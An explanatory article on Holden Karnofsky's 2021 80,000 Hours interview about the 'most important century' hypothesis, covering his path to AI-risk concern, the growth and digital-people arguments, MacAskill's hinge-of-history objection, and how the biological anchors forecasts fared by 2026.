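# Holden Karnofsky's 2021 80,000 Hours interview on the most important century

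## How Karnofsky came to the view, 2007 to 2021

Episode 109 of the 80,000 Hours Podcast is an interview with Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, about whether this is the most important century in human history. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, released the 2-hour-19-minute episode on 19 August 2021. Rob Wiblin, the organization's head of research, interviewed him mostly about "The Most Important Century", a series of essays Karnofsky was then publishing on his blog, Cold Takes. The conversation was so long that 80,000 Hours split it in half and released the rest as episode 110, *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, much of which is about careers. Wiblin told listeners at the start that Open Philanthropy was one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders. He was a sympathetic interviewer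 who called the essays outstanding, but he also spent about 18 minutes asking Karnofsky how the whole view could be wrong.

The essays defend the most important century hypothesis, which holds that this century may well decide the long-run future, mainly because of advanced AI. Karnofsky's May 2016 post *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* had defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Most of the people Karnofsky discussed these matters with belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. Many of them were longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

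### From bed nets to AI risk

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld were hedge fund employees in their early twenties with a few thousand dollars to give away. They wanted to find out how much good charities did, but the charity advisers they approached wanted to talk about the donors' wishes. In 2007 the two founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence behind them, such as those that hand out malaria nets or deworming pills in poor countries.

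Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell's meeting with Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who wanted to give away billions and told Karnofsky that they simply wished to do the most good possible. The joint project, at first under the name GiveWell Labs, began as an attempt to spend $1 million well without GiveWell's usual criteria. It took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and, according to GiveWell (2017), became an independent organization in June 2017. By the time of the interview it had recommended over $1 billion in grants. (Since November 2025 its name has been Coefficient Giving.)

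Karnofsky encountered the idea that AI might be dangerous in 2007, GiveWell's first year, when he met people such as Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman. They pointed him to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Karnofsky found the subject fascinating. He accepted that very powerful AI was possible in principle and that nothing guaranteed it would share human values. But hardly anyone with relevant credentials endorsed the institute, which he considered the most important fact about it. He assumed that experts had good counterarguments they were not bothering to write down. His fullest account of how his views developed from there is Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a personal document from 2016. It is more exact than what he told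 Wiblin from memory. For example, he dated GiveWell Labs to late 2012 in the interview, but GiveWell announced it in September 2011.

GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short blog post announcing that Karnofsky would attend a conference on the subject, records his view at the time. He thought the risks and upsides of AI were enormous and regretted that so many people laughed at them, but he did not think the institute was a good place to send money. In the comments, a reader named Paul Crowley asked whether anyone who values total utility could prefer even the best ordinary charity to one that slightly reduced the risk of human extinction. Karnofsky agreed with the literal point but thought it fell far short of showing that charities working on extinction risk were the best ones to support. None of the ideas he had heard for reducing the risk directly had convinced him that it would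 help by more than a negligible amount. It also bothered him that the arguments for working on extinction risk sounded as though they would be equally good whatever the facts about the world were.

Nick Beckstead pressed him on this in the same thread. Beckstead argued that a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction would save 70 million lives in expectation, counting only people already alive, which suggested to him that even a very small chance of achieving it could be worth funding. Karnofsky replied that low probabilities alone did not put him off, and that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the number. He would not invest when he knew only that the probability seemed very low and the case rested entirely on the size of the imagined payoff. He reserved the name Pascal's Mugging for such situations, after a thought experiment in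 which a stranger extracts money by promising an astronomically large reward. Beckstead answered that someone can be confident that a probability is above some minimum without being able to say what it is. He later worked on the Open Philanthropy research that underlies the essays.

In May 2012 Karnofsky posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched on an immensely powerful AI built to maximize a "Friendly" goal, however carefully its designers had checked the theory. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer design. A very advanced AI could be a "tool" rather than an "agent" that acts on its own conclusions, much as Google Maps finds and displays the best route but leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky guessed that this distinction explained why computer scientists ignored the institute. He told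 Wiblin that people should not overstate his old scepticism, since he had always been interested in the topic and had only declined to make big professional decisions based on it. That is a fair account of his view of the topic, because in the 2012 critique he called reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy. But it understates how critical he was of the institute, whose arguments he thought would make a catastrophe more likely if people accepted them.

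Karnofsky gave up his theory about the experts as he learned more about their views. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know people who worked on machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's worries or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular refutation in mind. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of AI that surpasses human ability. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and expected the field to ignore or pan it. Instead Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem of aligning AI with human values. The published criticisms struck Karnofsky as weak, and none of the critics in the field used his own argument about tools and agents. Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 settled the matter for him. He was also learning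 about reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, and he thought it might make an agent easier to build than a tool.

GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) recounts that Open Philanthropy named AI risk a priority cause in March 2015. That August, Open Philanthropy awarded $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the Puerto Rico conference, for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". The grant added to a $10 million programme that Elon Musk was funding. In May 2016, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would make a bigger bet on this cause that year than on any other, though not necessarily in dollars. That September, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he said he had gone from sceptic to advocate.

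Karnofsky took another five years to give the subject all his working time. In June 2021 he announced Alexander Berger's promotion in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*. Berger would run the foundation's work on global health and wellbeing while Karnofsky concentrated on the long-run future. Two months later, Karnofsky told Wiblin that he had only in the past year come to want to spend all his professional time on the long-run future.

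### Why he changed his mind

Asked what led him to this view, Karnofsky began with the experts. He said that AI researchers study what AI does today, which takes a different skill from forecasting when much more advanced AI will arrive, just as an engineer working on clean energy is not the obvious person to judge a climate projection. The researchers had mostly never examined the forecasts, so they had not rejected them. This removed a reason to doubt the forecasts but was not evidence that they were right, so he needed research of his own.

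He had also felt for years that anyone who claims the present is a special time in history bears a heavy burden of proof. That feeling weakened when he looked at longer stretches of time, because economic growth of a few percent a year, computers and space travel are all so recent that the present is a strange period on any view.

Karnofsky himself said that his job had also affected what he spent his time thinking about. GiveWell served individual donors who knew little about charities and needed recommendations they could check, so a wild argument about AI was no use to them. At Open Philanthropy he was free to take risks on such arguments, and doing so was closer to being his duty. He made a similar admission in the 2016 documents, where he wrote that the changes in his thinking had partly driven each other. As his opinion of effective altruists improved, he grew readier to believe that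 they had reasoned their arguments out well, and their early attention to AI was one reason his opinion of them improved. Someone who does not share his regard for that community has grounds to give his change of mind somewhat less weight, and he wrote at the time that he was not certain he had been right to make it.

### Track one and track two

Judging by how long he discussed it, a change in the form of the argument moved Karnofsky most. Inside Open Philanthropy, he distinguished two cases for working on AI risk, which he called track one and track two.

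Track two starts from philosophy. If civilization survives and spreads, the number of future people is astronomically large, so the best thing anyone can do is raise the odds that this future goes well. One then looks for something that might affect those odds and finds AI. The probability hardly matters, because if 10^30 future lives are at stake, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them is worth 10^18 lives in expectation, about a hundred million times the number of people now alive.

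Track one starts from the claim that a huge event may be coming, perhaps within decades, and that it deserves attention even on modest assumptions about the value of the future. As an illustration, Karnofsky counted preventing an AI catastrophe as 100 times as good as saving everyone on Earth. That figure is not obviously conservative, since it gives people who do not yet exist far more weight than the living. But the argument also works with a lower figure. Beckstead calculated in 2010 that reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million expected lives, without counting any future people.

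Karnofsky was uncomfortable making a large and unpopular bet on track two, though he did not think it a terrible argument. He told Wiblin that he did not know whether he was right about his values or about population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with how to value the existence of additional people. His 2010 complaint also applies to track two, which sounds equally good under almost any set of facts. Track one requires the event to be reasonably likely, so evidence can count against it. For example, he said that if careful projections showed that computing power would stop getting cheaper in ten years, with nothing else in prospect, he would lose much of his urgency and fall back on the philosophical case, which he found less compelling but not worthless.

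Track one's argument supports spending only if the event is likely and the spending would change how it turns out. The second premise gets less attention in the interview. Karnofsky had rejected it in 2010, when he could not put the Singularity Institute's probability of success above any threshold, however low. The research he later commissioned dealt mainly with how likely and how large the event was, and in 2021 he was much less sure of what would help.

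### The reports and the series

Open Philanthropy began a project called Worldview Investigations around the start of 2019. Its staff were steering large amounts of money and talent by a belief that rested, in Karnofsky's telling, on whiteboard sessions, private conversations and Google Docs, where no sceptic could read and criticize it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalled the team's aim: a thoughtful outsider who did not trust the foundation's people should be able to follow their reasoning about AI and either come round to it or tell them where it went wrong. The model was GiveWell's public write-ups on malaria nets. Karnofsky named five of the resulting reports on air:

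- Joe Carlsmith estimated how much computation it would take to match what the human brain does.
- Ajeya Cotra used her method of biological anchors, which compares the computation that transformative AI needs with that of brains and evolution, to forecast when such AI would arrive.
- Tom Davidson, in a report on "semi-informative priors", worked out what to expect about that date from little more than the effort people have put into AI and will put in.
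- Davidson also examined whether advanced AI could drive explosive economic growth.
- David Roodman extrapolated the whole of human economic history, after Karnofsky had asked him to leave AI out of his thinking.

Carlsmith recalled that an early slogan for the team's questions was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". He put three of these five reports under "soon" and two under "big". None is about whether the outcome would be bad. The essays have the same emphasis, and Karnofsky complained to Wiblin that readers kept thinking he was predicting paradise or ruin when he meant that either was possible.

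The reports were public but long and technical, and nobody had explained how they fitted together. Karnofsky said it was driving him crazy that he could not point people to one place that laid out the whole argument. He wrote much of the series in his own time and did not claim a grand strategy for it, but he did have a practical motive. The foundation was giving tens of millions of dollars to longtermist causes and had far more available. He thought the main constraint was no longer money but a shortage of people who saw the world as his team did, because people who don't are seldom in a position to propose projects the team would be excited to fund. Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series* adds that he hoped either to win more attention for the thesis or to give critics more chances to change his mind.

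On the same page, Karnofsky makes "few-to-no claims to originality" for the thesis and credits the Open Philanthropy team, years of conversation with Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, and the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Dario Amodei is the brother of Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, whom he thanks for reading the earliest drafts. Both siblings had recently co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Several of the people who shaped the argument therefore had careers in the field it concerns. The reports, Bostrom's book and the essays come from one fairly small circle, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

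Wiblin asked how the series differed from *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky replied that Bostrom's book is about what could happen eventually and only briefly discusses whether it could happen soon, whereas he had put most of his own effort into how one would estimate the date and why a date this century is not too outlandish to consider. He also wanted to look beyond whether humanity goes extinct. If people alive now may determine what a civilization lasting billions of years will be like, they have to ask what kind of civilization they want, and he believed that even effective altruists had given this little thought.

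## The argument as he made it in August 2021

Late in the interview, Wiblin asked Karnofsky to recap the series, and he made three claims. The first was that humanity could eventually build a stable, galaxy-wide civilization made up largely of people living in software. The second was that this could happen much sooner than people imagine, because economic growth might start to accelerate again, and what sounds like 100,000 years of progress could then take ten years or even one. The third was that AI could cause this acceleration, and that the available estimates, which he called far from perfect, suggest it will do so this century. For listeners who found this too crazy to consider, he added that the present is a strange time on any view, a point that had eased his own doubts.

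A galactic civilization at some distant date would make the present era special. Only the claims about speed and AI single out this century.

### Why every view is "wild"

Karnofsky opened the series in July 2021 with the thesis that this century could determine the galaxy's future for tens of billions of years. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he granted that this sounds wild and asked what the tamer views imply.

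If expansion into space begins 100,000 years from now, people alive today would still be among the first of a vast number of intelligent beings who will ever live in the galaxy. Karnofsky estimated that even at the speed of a present-day spacecraft, settlers would reach the galaxy's outer edge in about 1.5 billion years, a short time compared with the tens of billions of years that such a civilization might last. If humanity instead stays on Earth forever, we are living through a few centuries of rapid growth that will be unique in millions of years of human existence. Karnofsky also thought it odd to be sure that a species less than a century into space travel will never get far.

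Wiblin offered the dullest future he could think of, in which people just get a bit richer and have more interesting phones. Karnofsky asked how long that was supposed to go on. His answer comes from *This Can't Go On*, which adapts a calculation from the blog Overcoming Bias. It assumes growth of 2% a year, roughly the recent rate in the United States and lower than the rate for the world as a whole. At 2%, the economy doubles every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be 1.02^8200, or about 3×10^70, times its present size. The Milky Way has about 5.4×10^69 atoms, using a high estimate of its mass and pretending that all of it is hydrogen, the lightest element. Each atom would therefore have to support roughly six economies the size of today's. More atoms lie outside the galaxy, but nobody could reach them in that time without travelling faster than light. Energy would run out sooner.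 Karnofsky cited another blogger's estimate that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would equal the output of all the galaxy's stars within 2,500 years.

None of this proves that growth at 2% is physically impossible for that long. Economic output measures the value of what people produce, which can rise without using more matter, and some readers objected that human creativity might keep improving life indefinitely. Karnofsky wrote a follow-up for them, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He had already acknowledged in the original essay that a civilization might pack that much value into an atom, but only after changing far more than humanity has changed in all its history. That is enough for his argument, because such a future would not be dull. If no such civilization arises, growth must at some point slow to a stop, explode until it hits its limits, or collapse in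 a catastrophe. The calculation gives no date for any of these outcomes and leaves room for about 82 more centuries like this one.

### Why growth could accelerate

Karnofsky stressed that constant growth would do nothing very dramatic by 2100. He thought people who quote the futurist Ray Kurzweil sometimes suggest that ordinary exponential growth is already heading for infinity. He guessed that 2% growth would make the economy four times as large by the end of the century. Wiblin calculated seven times, which would be right for a hundred years. The correct factor for 79 years is 1.02^79, or about 4.8, but Karnofsky's point holds with any of these figures.

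Karnofsky meant accelerating growth, in which the yearly percentage rate itself keeps rising. *The Duplicator* uses a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes instant copies of people to explain how this could happen. In standard models, an economy's output depends on its labour, capital and productivity. More people provide more labour, but they also have more ideas, which raise productivity. If people respond to higher output by having more children, the result is a feedback loop in which more resources support more people, who have more ideas, which produce more resources. Karnofsky thought the economy worked this way for most of history.

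The demographic transition broke the loop a couple of hundred years ago. As people became richer they had fewer children, so extra output made them richer without adding to the number of people having ideas. Growth has since held fairly steady at a few percent a year. A duplicator would restore the loop, because a rich society could turn its output into more researchers without waiting twenty years for them to grow up.

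A little algebra shows why such a loop is so explosive. Suppose that the growth rate rises as the power b of output, so that g = g₀ × (Y/Y₀)^b, where Y₀ and g₀ are today's output and growth rate. If b is zero, growth is constant. If b is positive, the solution is

Y = Y₀ × (1 − b × g₀ × t)^(−1/b),

and output becomes infinite after 1/(b × g₀) years. With b = 0.5 and g₀ = 2%, that is 100 years. These are numbers chosen for illustration, and they give the following path:

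| Years from now | Growth rate by then | Output, accelerating | Output, constant 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.7% | 1.8 times today's | 1.6 times today's |
| 50 | 4% | 4 times | 2.7 times |
| 90 | 20% | 100 times | 6 times |
| 99 | 200% | 10,000 times | 7 times |

The curve reaches infinity at a finite date because each doubling takes only about 71% as long as the one before. The first takes 29 years, the next 21, and the next 15, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century. The two paths are hard to tell apart for the first few decades.

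The curve that Roodman fitted to past world output goes to infinity before the end of this century. Karnofsky took this to mean that the economy would grow as fast as possible until it hit some limit, and he calculated that explosive growth would reach such limits fairly soon. By the same calculation as before, an economy that doubled every year would use up the galaxy's atoms in at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would do so in 20.

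Roodman's curve fits the last few centuries less well, because growth has not accelerated during them. Karnofsky called this a temporary slowdown, no more than a heartbeat on the scale of history. He acknowledged an open debate about whether Roodman had fitted the right sort of curve, but thought there was a case for explosive growth this century either way. However, a curve cannot show that a slowdown is temporary without a reason to expect the loop to resume. Roodman's result therefore adds little to the forecast unless AI or something like it can replace the missing people.

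Karnofsky also noted that the loop speeds up progress only if the population grows faster than ideas get harder to find. His toy example begins with 100 people producing 100 units of resources. It takes 10 units to make one more copy of a person, and the first year's ideas raise productivity by 5%. The numbers soon become too large for his spreadsheet, whereas a version in which the population only grows exponentially runs for about a thousand years without trouble. The example shows how much growth depends on turning output into people, but not how hard real discoveries will be.

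### PASTA

There is no duplicator, but Karnofsky thought that AI could do the same job. He described AI that can do everything people do to advance science and technology, and called it PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement." With PASTA, more resources would mean more AI researchers, who would have more ideas, and those ideas would again lead to more resources.

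Wiblin objected that science is not like chess, where a machine can tell whether it has won. Karnofsky thought the difference was one of degree. He said that human brains already do science and are small, numerous and made of cheap materials, so he saw no reason why people would never build a computer that did the same. Humans did no science for most of their history, yet a person can learn it within a lifetime. He suggested a measurable goal for an AI, which was to learn as much from a training video as a human does, judged by its answers to a test. He admitted that success would be much harder to define than in a game and that the machine would need far more computing power. The existence of brains is good evidence that such a machine is possible, but much weaker evidence about when it will arrive. For the date, he relied mainly on Cotra's biological anchors method, which gave roughly a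 50% chance by 2055.

PASTA would matter only if it were cheap enough to run in large numbers. Karnofsky said that nothing he described would follow if one automated scientist cost the whole world's output for a year. He expected it to be cheap because of how deep learning works. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, played an enormous number of games against itself before it was any good. Once it was trained, its makers could copy it as often as they liked, and running each copy took only a small fraction of the computation used to train it. If, for example, training an automated scientist took as much computation as running it for a million years, anyone with enough hardware to train it in one year could then run about a million copies at once on the same hardware.

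Karnofsky imagined that the first such system might cost something like $100 billion to train, which a government might be able to afford. He expected enough copies to follow to bring the cost down further, which would allow more copies, but he did not say how many. His compression of 100,000 years into ten illustrates the scale he had in mind and does not come from a model. Economists and others have since questioned how completely AI must take over research before growth explodes.

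### Digital people and lock-in

When asked what all this research would produce, Karnofsky said one answer was that he had no idea, and that this might be reason enough to worry. He gave the example of digital people, which are simulations of people detailed enough to respond to everything as the originals would. He explained the idea with a football video game in which the player Jerry Rice looked more realistic every year. If the designers kept going until the simulated Rice joked with his virtual children and filed his virtual taxes exactly as the real one would, they would have made a digital person.

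In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky emphasized that digital people, like other software, could be copied, run at different speeds and placed in any environment that can be programmed. He thought immortality, which fiction about uploaded minds tends to dwell on, mattered comparatively little. An organization could make a hundred copies of its best engineer, each fresh from a holiday. A digital person could send a copy off to meditate for several years at high speed and see whether it helped, a far cleaner experiment than social scientists can run today. Digital people could also live anywhere with metal, energy and a way of cooling a computer, so they could settle other star systems much more easily than biological humans could.

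Whoever controls the software, however, controls the people in it. That person could abolish disease and violence or inflict torture. They could also bring about lock-in, in which a civilization's values or rulers stay fixed for a very long time. Rulers today die and their successors change things, but digital people need not age, and a ruler could program the environment to return to an earlier state whenever he lost an election. Someone outside could still break into the server or destroy it, but after a long expansion through space it might be light-years from anyone who wanted to. The same technique could protect human rights permanently. Karnofsky found the prospect frightening because somebody might settle such questions for billions of years without much thought, perhaps just because he wanted to be president.

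He also argued that digital people would be conscious. The *Digital People FAQ* on Cold Takes sets out two thought experiments. In one, which Karnofsky credited on air to the philosopher David Chalmers, surgeons replace his neurons one at a time with electronic devices that send the same signals. His behaviour never changes, so he never remarks that his experience is fading, and he concludes that he would not notice any fading. In the other, he asks a digital copy of himself whether it is conscious, and it says yes for the same reasons he would. He thought that consciousness, whatever it is, must be what causes people to say they have it, and that the material of the brain plays no part in that.

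A sceptic can reject that last premise, because a copy's claim to be conscious is not evidence if the copy would make it whether or not it felt anything. Karnofsky called his view the better bet, and his main conclusion does not depend on it. Unconscious copies would be just as productive and could still determine what the galaxy looked like, including for biological humans. Less would be at stake, though, because what happened to the copies themselves might not matter.

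The feasibility of digital people is a more serious gap. Karnofsky agreed that neuroscientists were nowhere near understanding the brain well enough to simulate one, and he expected digital people within decades only because PASTA might do the necessary research. Open Philanthropy had not looked into whether they were possible because, he said, its staff found the idea intuitive and had met little resistance to it, though he added that this might reflect which sceptics they talked to. He also knew of few thorough analyses of lock-in. He told Wiblin that if he learned digital people were impossible, he would still guess that the future would be about as crazy, but his confidence would fall to something like 50/50. Open Philanthropy's commissioned reports therefore supported the claims about speed and dates much more than the claim about what kind of civilization would result.

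### The burden of proof

When Karnofsky described to Wiblin his old worry about the burden of proof, he credited one version of it to the philosopher William MacAskill. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), MacAskill asked how likely it is that we are among the most influential people who will ever live. He measured influence by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a unit of resources now rather than investing it for later.

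MacAskill began from the principle that, before looking at the evidence, people should reason as though they were drawn at random from everyone who will ever live. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is one in 100 million. Raising the second probability to one in ten takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about 10 million, which means evidence 10 million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. He estimated that a randomized trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3. A critic of Karnofsky's essays later similarly calculated that Karnofsky would need a Bayes factor of about 2.5 million to go from a prior of 1 in 10 million to a probability of 1 in 5.

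Large updates are not always suspicious. Anyone who deals out a shuffled pack of cards ends up believing in a sequence that had a probability of about 1 in 10^68. MacAskill answered that living at the hinge of history is more like finding the pack in perfect order, which makes one suspect that nobody shuffled it. He thought that when people conclude they live at the most important moment ever, the most likely explanation is a mistake in their reasoning.

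Some people suspect a different explanation, that we live in a simulation. A galactic civilization might well want to rerun the period in which it began, and then many of the people who seem to live through that period would be simulated. Karnofsky did not find this absurd. He told Wiblin that he had trouble taking the most important century seriously until its supporters were willing to discuss the simulation idea. He and his colleagues concluded that it changes some of the numbers, such as those in *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom's essay on the size of the possible future, but not what anyone should do. He gave few of their reasons in the interview. The conclusion is easier to accept on track one than on track two, whose astronomical number of future lives may never exist if the galaxy is only simulated.

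In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), Andreas Mogensen, a colleague of MacAskill's at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, objected to the prior itself. He pointed out that MacAskill had assumed a vast future population, but many people who consider this era decisive do so because humanity may soon die out. If the number of people to come is uncertain, one should average the chance of being among the most influential over the possible futures. With N as the future population in millions, the prior is E(1/N), not 1/E(N). A 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last makes the prior at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion.

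The correction is right, but it supports Karnofsky's argument less than it supports the case of people who worry mainly about extinction. Nearly all the added probability comes from futures in which hardly anyone lives after us who could have as much influence as we do. Karnofsky also claimed that people alive now might shape a civilization that later fills the galaxy, and MacAskill's tiny prior still applies to those futures.

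MacAskill's second argument was historical. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves, accepted slavery and knew nothing of most threats to humanity's survival, so that person would have done better to pass resources on to us. By the same reasoning, we should pass ours on to later people who know more. Mogensen replied that the argument depends on an unclear line between spending and investing, because much of what earlier people could achieve came through their influence on later people. He added that it implies the present is more influential than every earlier period, which is improbable by MacAskill's own sampling rule. Waiting also has a practical problem, because if lock-in came this century, money saved for wiser descendants would arrive too late.

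Karnofsky published his own answer, *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), two days before the episode. He argued that transformative AI within decades is a less extraordinary claim than it seems, because there are many reasons to consider this century special apart from AI. The main one is the "wild" argument about growth. MacAskill accepted much of that argument. He made the same calculation about atoms and called rapid economic and technological progress the strongest argument against his own position. But he thought it showed only that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, and this gives no reason to pick this century over a later one.

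If the decisive century is certain to be one of the 82 or so that could see growth like today's, and each is equally likely, the chance that it is this one is about 1 in 82. Raising that to 1 in 5 takes a Bayes factor of only about 20. MacAskill was more cautious and considered someone who gives a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, which he took to last about 10,000 years. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that comes to 1 in 1,000 for each, and reaching 1 in 5 takes a Bayes factor of about 250. So Karnofsky's "wild" argument meets most of the burden of proof, if one accepts its premises. The rest has to come from evidence that AI will arrive this century and that its arrival, rather than some later upheaval, will be the decisive event.

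MacAskill has since taken up the same scenario. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers how AI might produce a century of progress in a decade, and lists value lock-in among the challenges this would bring.

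## Criticism and the record of the forecasts, 2021 to 2026

Karnofsky's argument applies to this century in particular only if transformative AI arrives in it. He took his dates for that arrival mainly from Cotra's biological anchors, which project when somebody will be able to afford the computation needed to train such an AI.

### How biological anchors works

Training a modern AI model takes an enormous amount of trial and error, and the cost depends on the size of the network and the length of the task. A bigger network does more computation on every try. A longer task also makes each try more expensive, so a million attempts at labelling a photograph cost far less than a million attempts at a month-long experiment. In his summary for lay readers, Karnofsky explained that Cotra assumed a network ten times the size of a human brain, in case brains are better designed than software. She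 tried several task lengths, from seconds to years. Her technical reviewers argued about task length more than any other part, because many long tasks break down into short ones. For example, a model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay without having practised on a million essays.

Cotra took a weighted average of these estimates and some odder ones, including the computation performed by all animal brains during evolution. In 2021 a training run at the high end of the estimates would have cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. But she expected the price to fall as chips got cheaper and algorithms more efficient, and the AI industry to grow until it could spend $1 trillion or more on a single model. Her forecast depends on when the industry could afford the required training run.

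From this Karnofsky took the chance of transformative AI to be more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. His own odds in *Are we trending toward transformative AI?* (2021) were slightly more cautious, at more than 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky admitted that the method involved a lot of guesswork. The projections of computing power simply extended a mathematical curve, and he hoped someone would soon replace them with a proper study of how long chips can keep improving. AI might also need fundamentally different algorithms, in which case computing power would not be the bottleneck. He thought sceptics who say so must also believe that a few decades of growing talent and funding won't produce those algorithms. No established field of experts existed to check the AI forecasts. Climate forecasts also rely on complicated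 models, but universities train climatologists, who broadly agree, whereas AI forecasting amounted to a few people writing reports. Karnofsky didn't think it crazy to wait for a consensus, but he thought people who want to act early can't wait for one.

In the interview, Karnofsky mostly discussed ways AI might come later than Cotra expected. In his written summary, he also gave reasons it might come sooner, such as a much more efficient way of training, and he thought these reasons more likely to be correct. He still kept to dates close to hers because he preferred to err on the side of caution.

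### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute Karnofsky had criticized in 2012, attacked the method on 1 December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue about forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks. It opens in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who projected in his book *Mind Children* that AI would reach that level by about 2010. Yudkowsky thought that estimates of this kind never work, because the amount of computation a brain uses is no guide to how much an AI will need. Cotra's figure was some ten trillion times the one that earlier forecasters had taken from the brain. Her many caveats did not reassure him. He thought that a long, careful report would give the numbers an authority they didn't deserve, and that so much uncertainty was a reason to discard them.

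He separately thought her dates were too late. Even if existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, he expected researchers to find better ones before then.

Karnofsky replied later that month, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, that Yudkowsky had mostly attacked assumptions that Cotra explicitly did not make. Her method was the biggest influence on his own forecast of when AI would arrive, apart from his trust in other people's judgment. But he did not think it gave a reason to change their minds to people who already expected AI sooner for unrelated reasons. He had argued similarly in November in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard and defended the method as a way to set limits on the date.

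Treating Cotra's forecast as a limit on how late AI might arrive is a reasonable defence of the most important century hypothesis. If even a crude and wasteful way of building AI becomes affordable before 2100, it is hard to be confident that AI won't arrive by then, and better methods only bring the date forward. But the forecast doesn't limit how early AI might arrive. Someone choosing a career or making grants in 2021 would have planned quite differently for 2030 than for 2055, and Cotra's numbers gave them little reason to plan for 2030.

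### Where the forecast went wrong

Nobody can check the forecast date until transformative AI arrives, but data from the years since have tested the assumptions behind it. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute in *Biological Anchors* (2022) and concluded only that Cotra's report had changed his views by more than zero. He returned to it in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, drawing on work by John Crox. In 2025, Crox had compared the assumptions in Tom Davidson's later version of the model with data from the research group Epoch AI.

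Cotra and Davidson came close on how fast companies would raise their spending and how fast chips would get cheaper, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They did not allow for companies also training their models for longer. Their serious mistake was to assume that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Together, these factors made effective computation grow 10.7-fold a year, where Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold.

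An error like this compounds. Alexander speaks of twelve orders of magnitude to cross, which is a factor of a trillion. At a steady rate of growth, the number of years needed is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly factor:

| Yearly growth in computing power | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Effective computation | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed (2.8×) | As assumed (1.3×) | 3.6× | 22 |
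| Actual (3.6×) | As assumed (1.3×) | 4.7× | 18 |
| As assumed (2.8×) | Actual (3×) | 8.4× | 13 |
| Actual (3.6×) | Actual (3×) | 10.7× | 12 |

The real models use a range of requirements and growth rates that change over time, so their dates differ from these. But the table shows that algorithms account for most of the error. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's full model, it gave a date of 2030.

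Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, which meant efficiency rose about 68% a year. Cotra suspected that progress towards an AI able to transform the world would be slower than progress on a neat benchmark, so she used a lower rate. Her lower rate made the error worse, but 68% would also have been far too low. Later research found that the measured rate of progress can differ tenfold between tasks. Progress is slow on easy tasks, such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and faster at the frontier.

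Karnofsky had told Wiblin that the projections of computing power were among the parts most in need of work, and had guessed correctly that the simple curves would not look wildly off once somebody did that work. Other critics came closer to the real fault. A blogger called Nostalgebraist complained that the elaborate model depended on one or two numbers, chiefly the assumption that chips would keep improving, and briefly mentioned that the forecast for algorithms relied on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organization Apollo Research objected that Cotra had used single values instead of ranges for quantities such as algorithmic progress, which made her result overconfident. Her model assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

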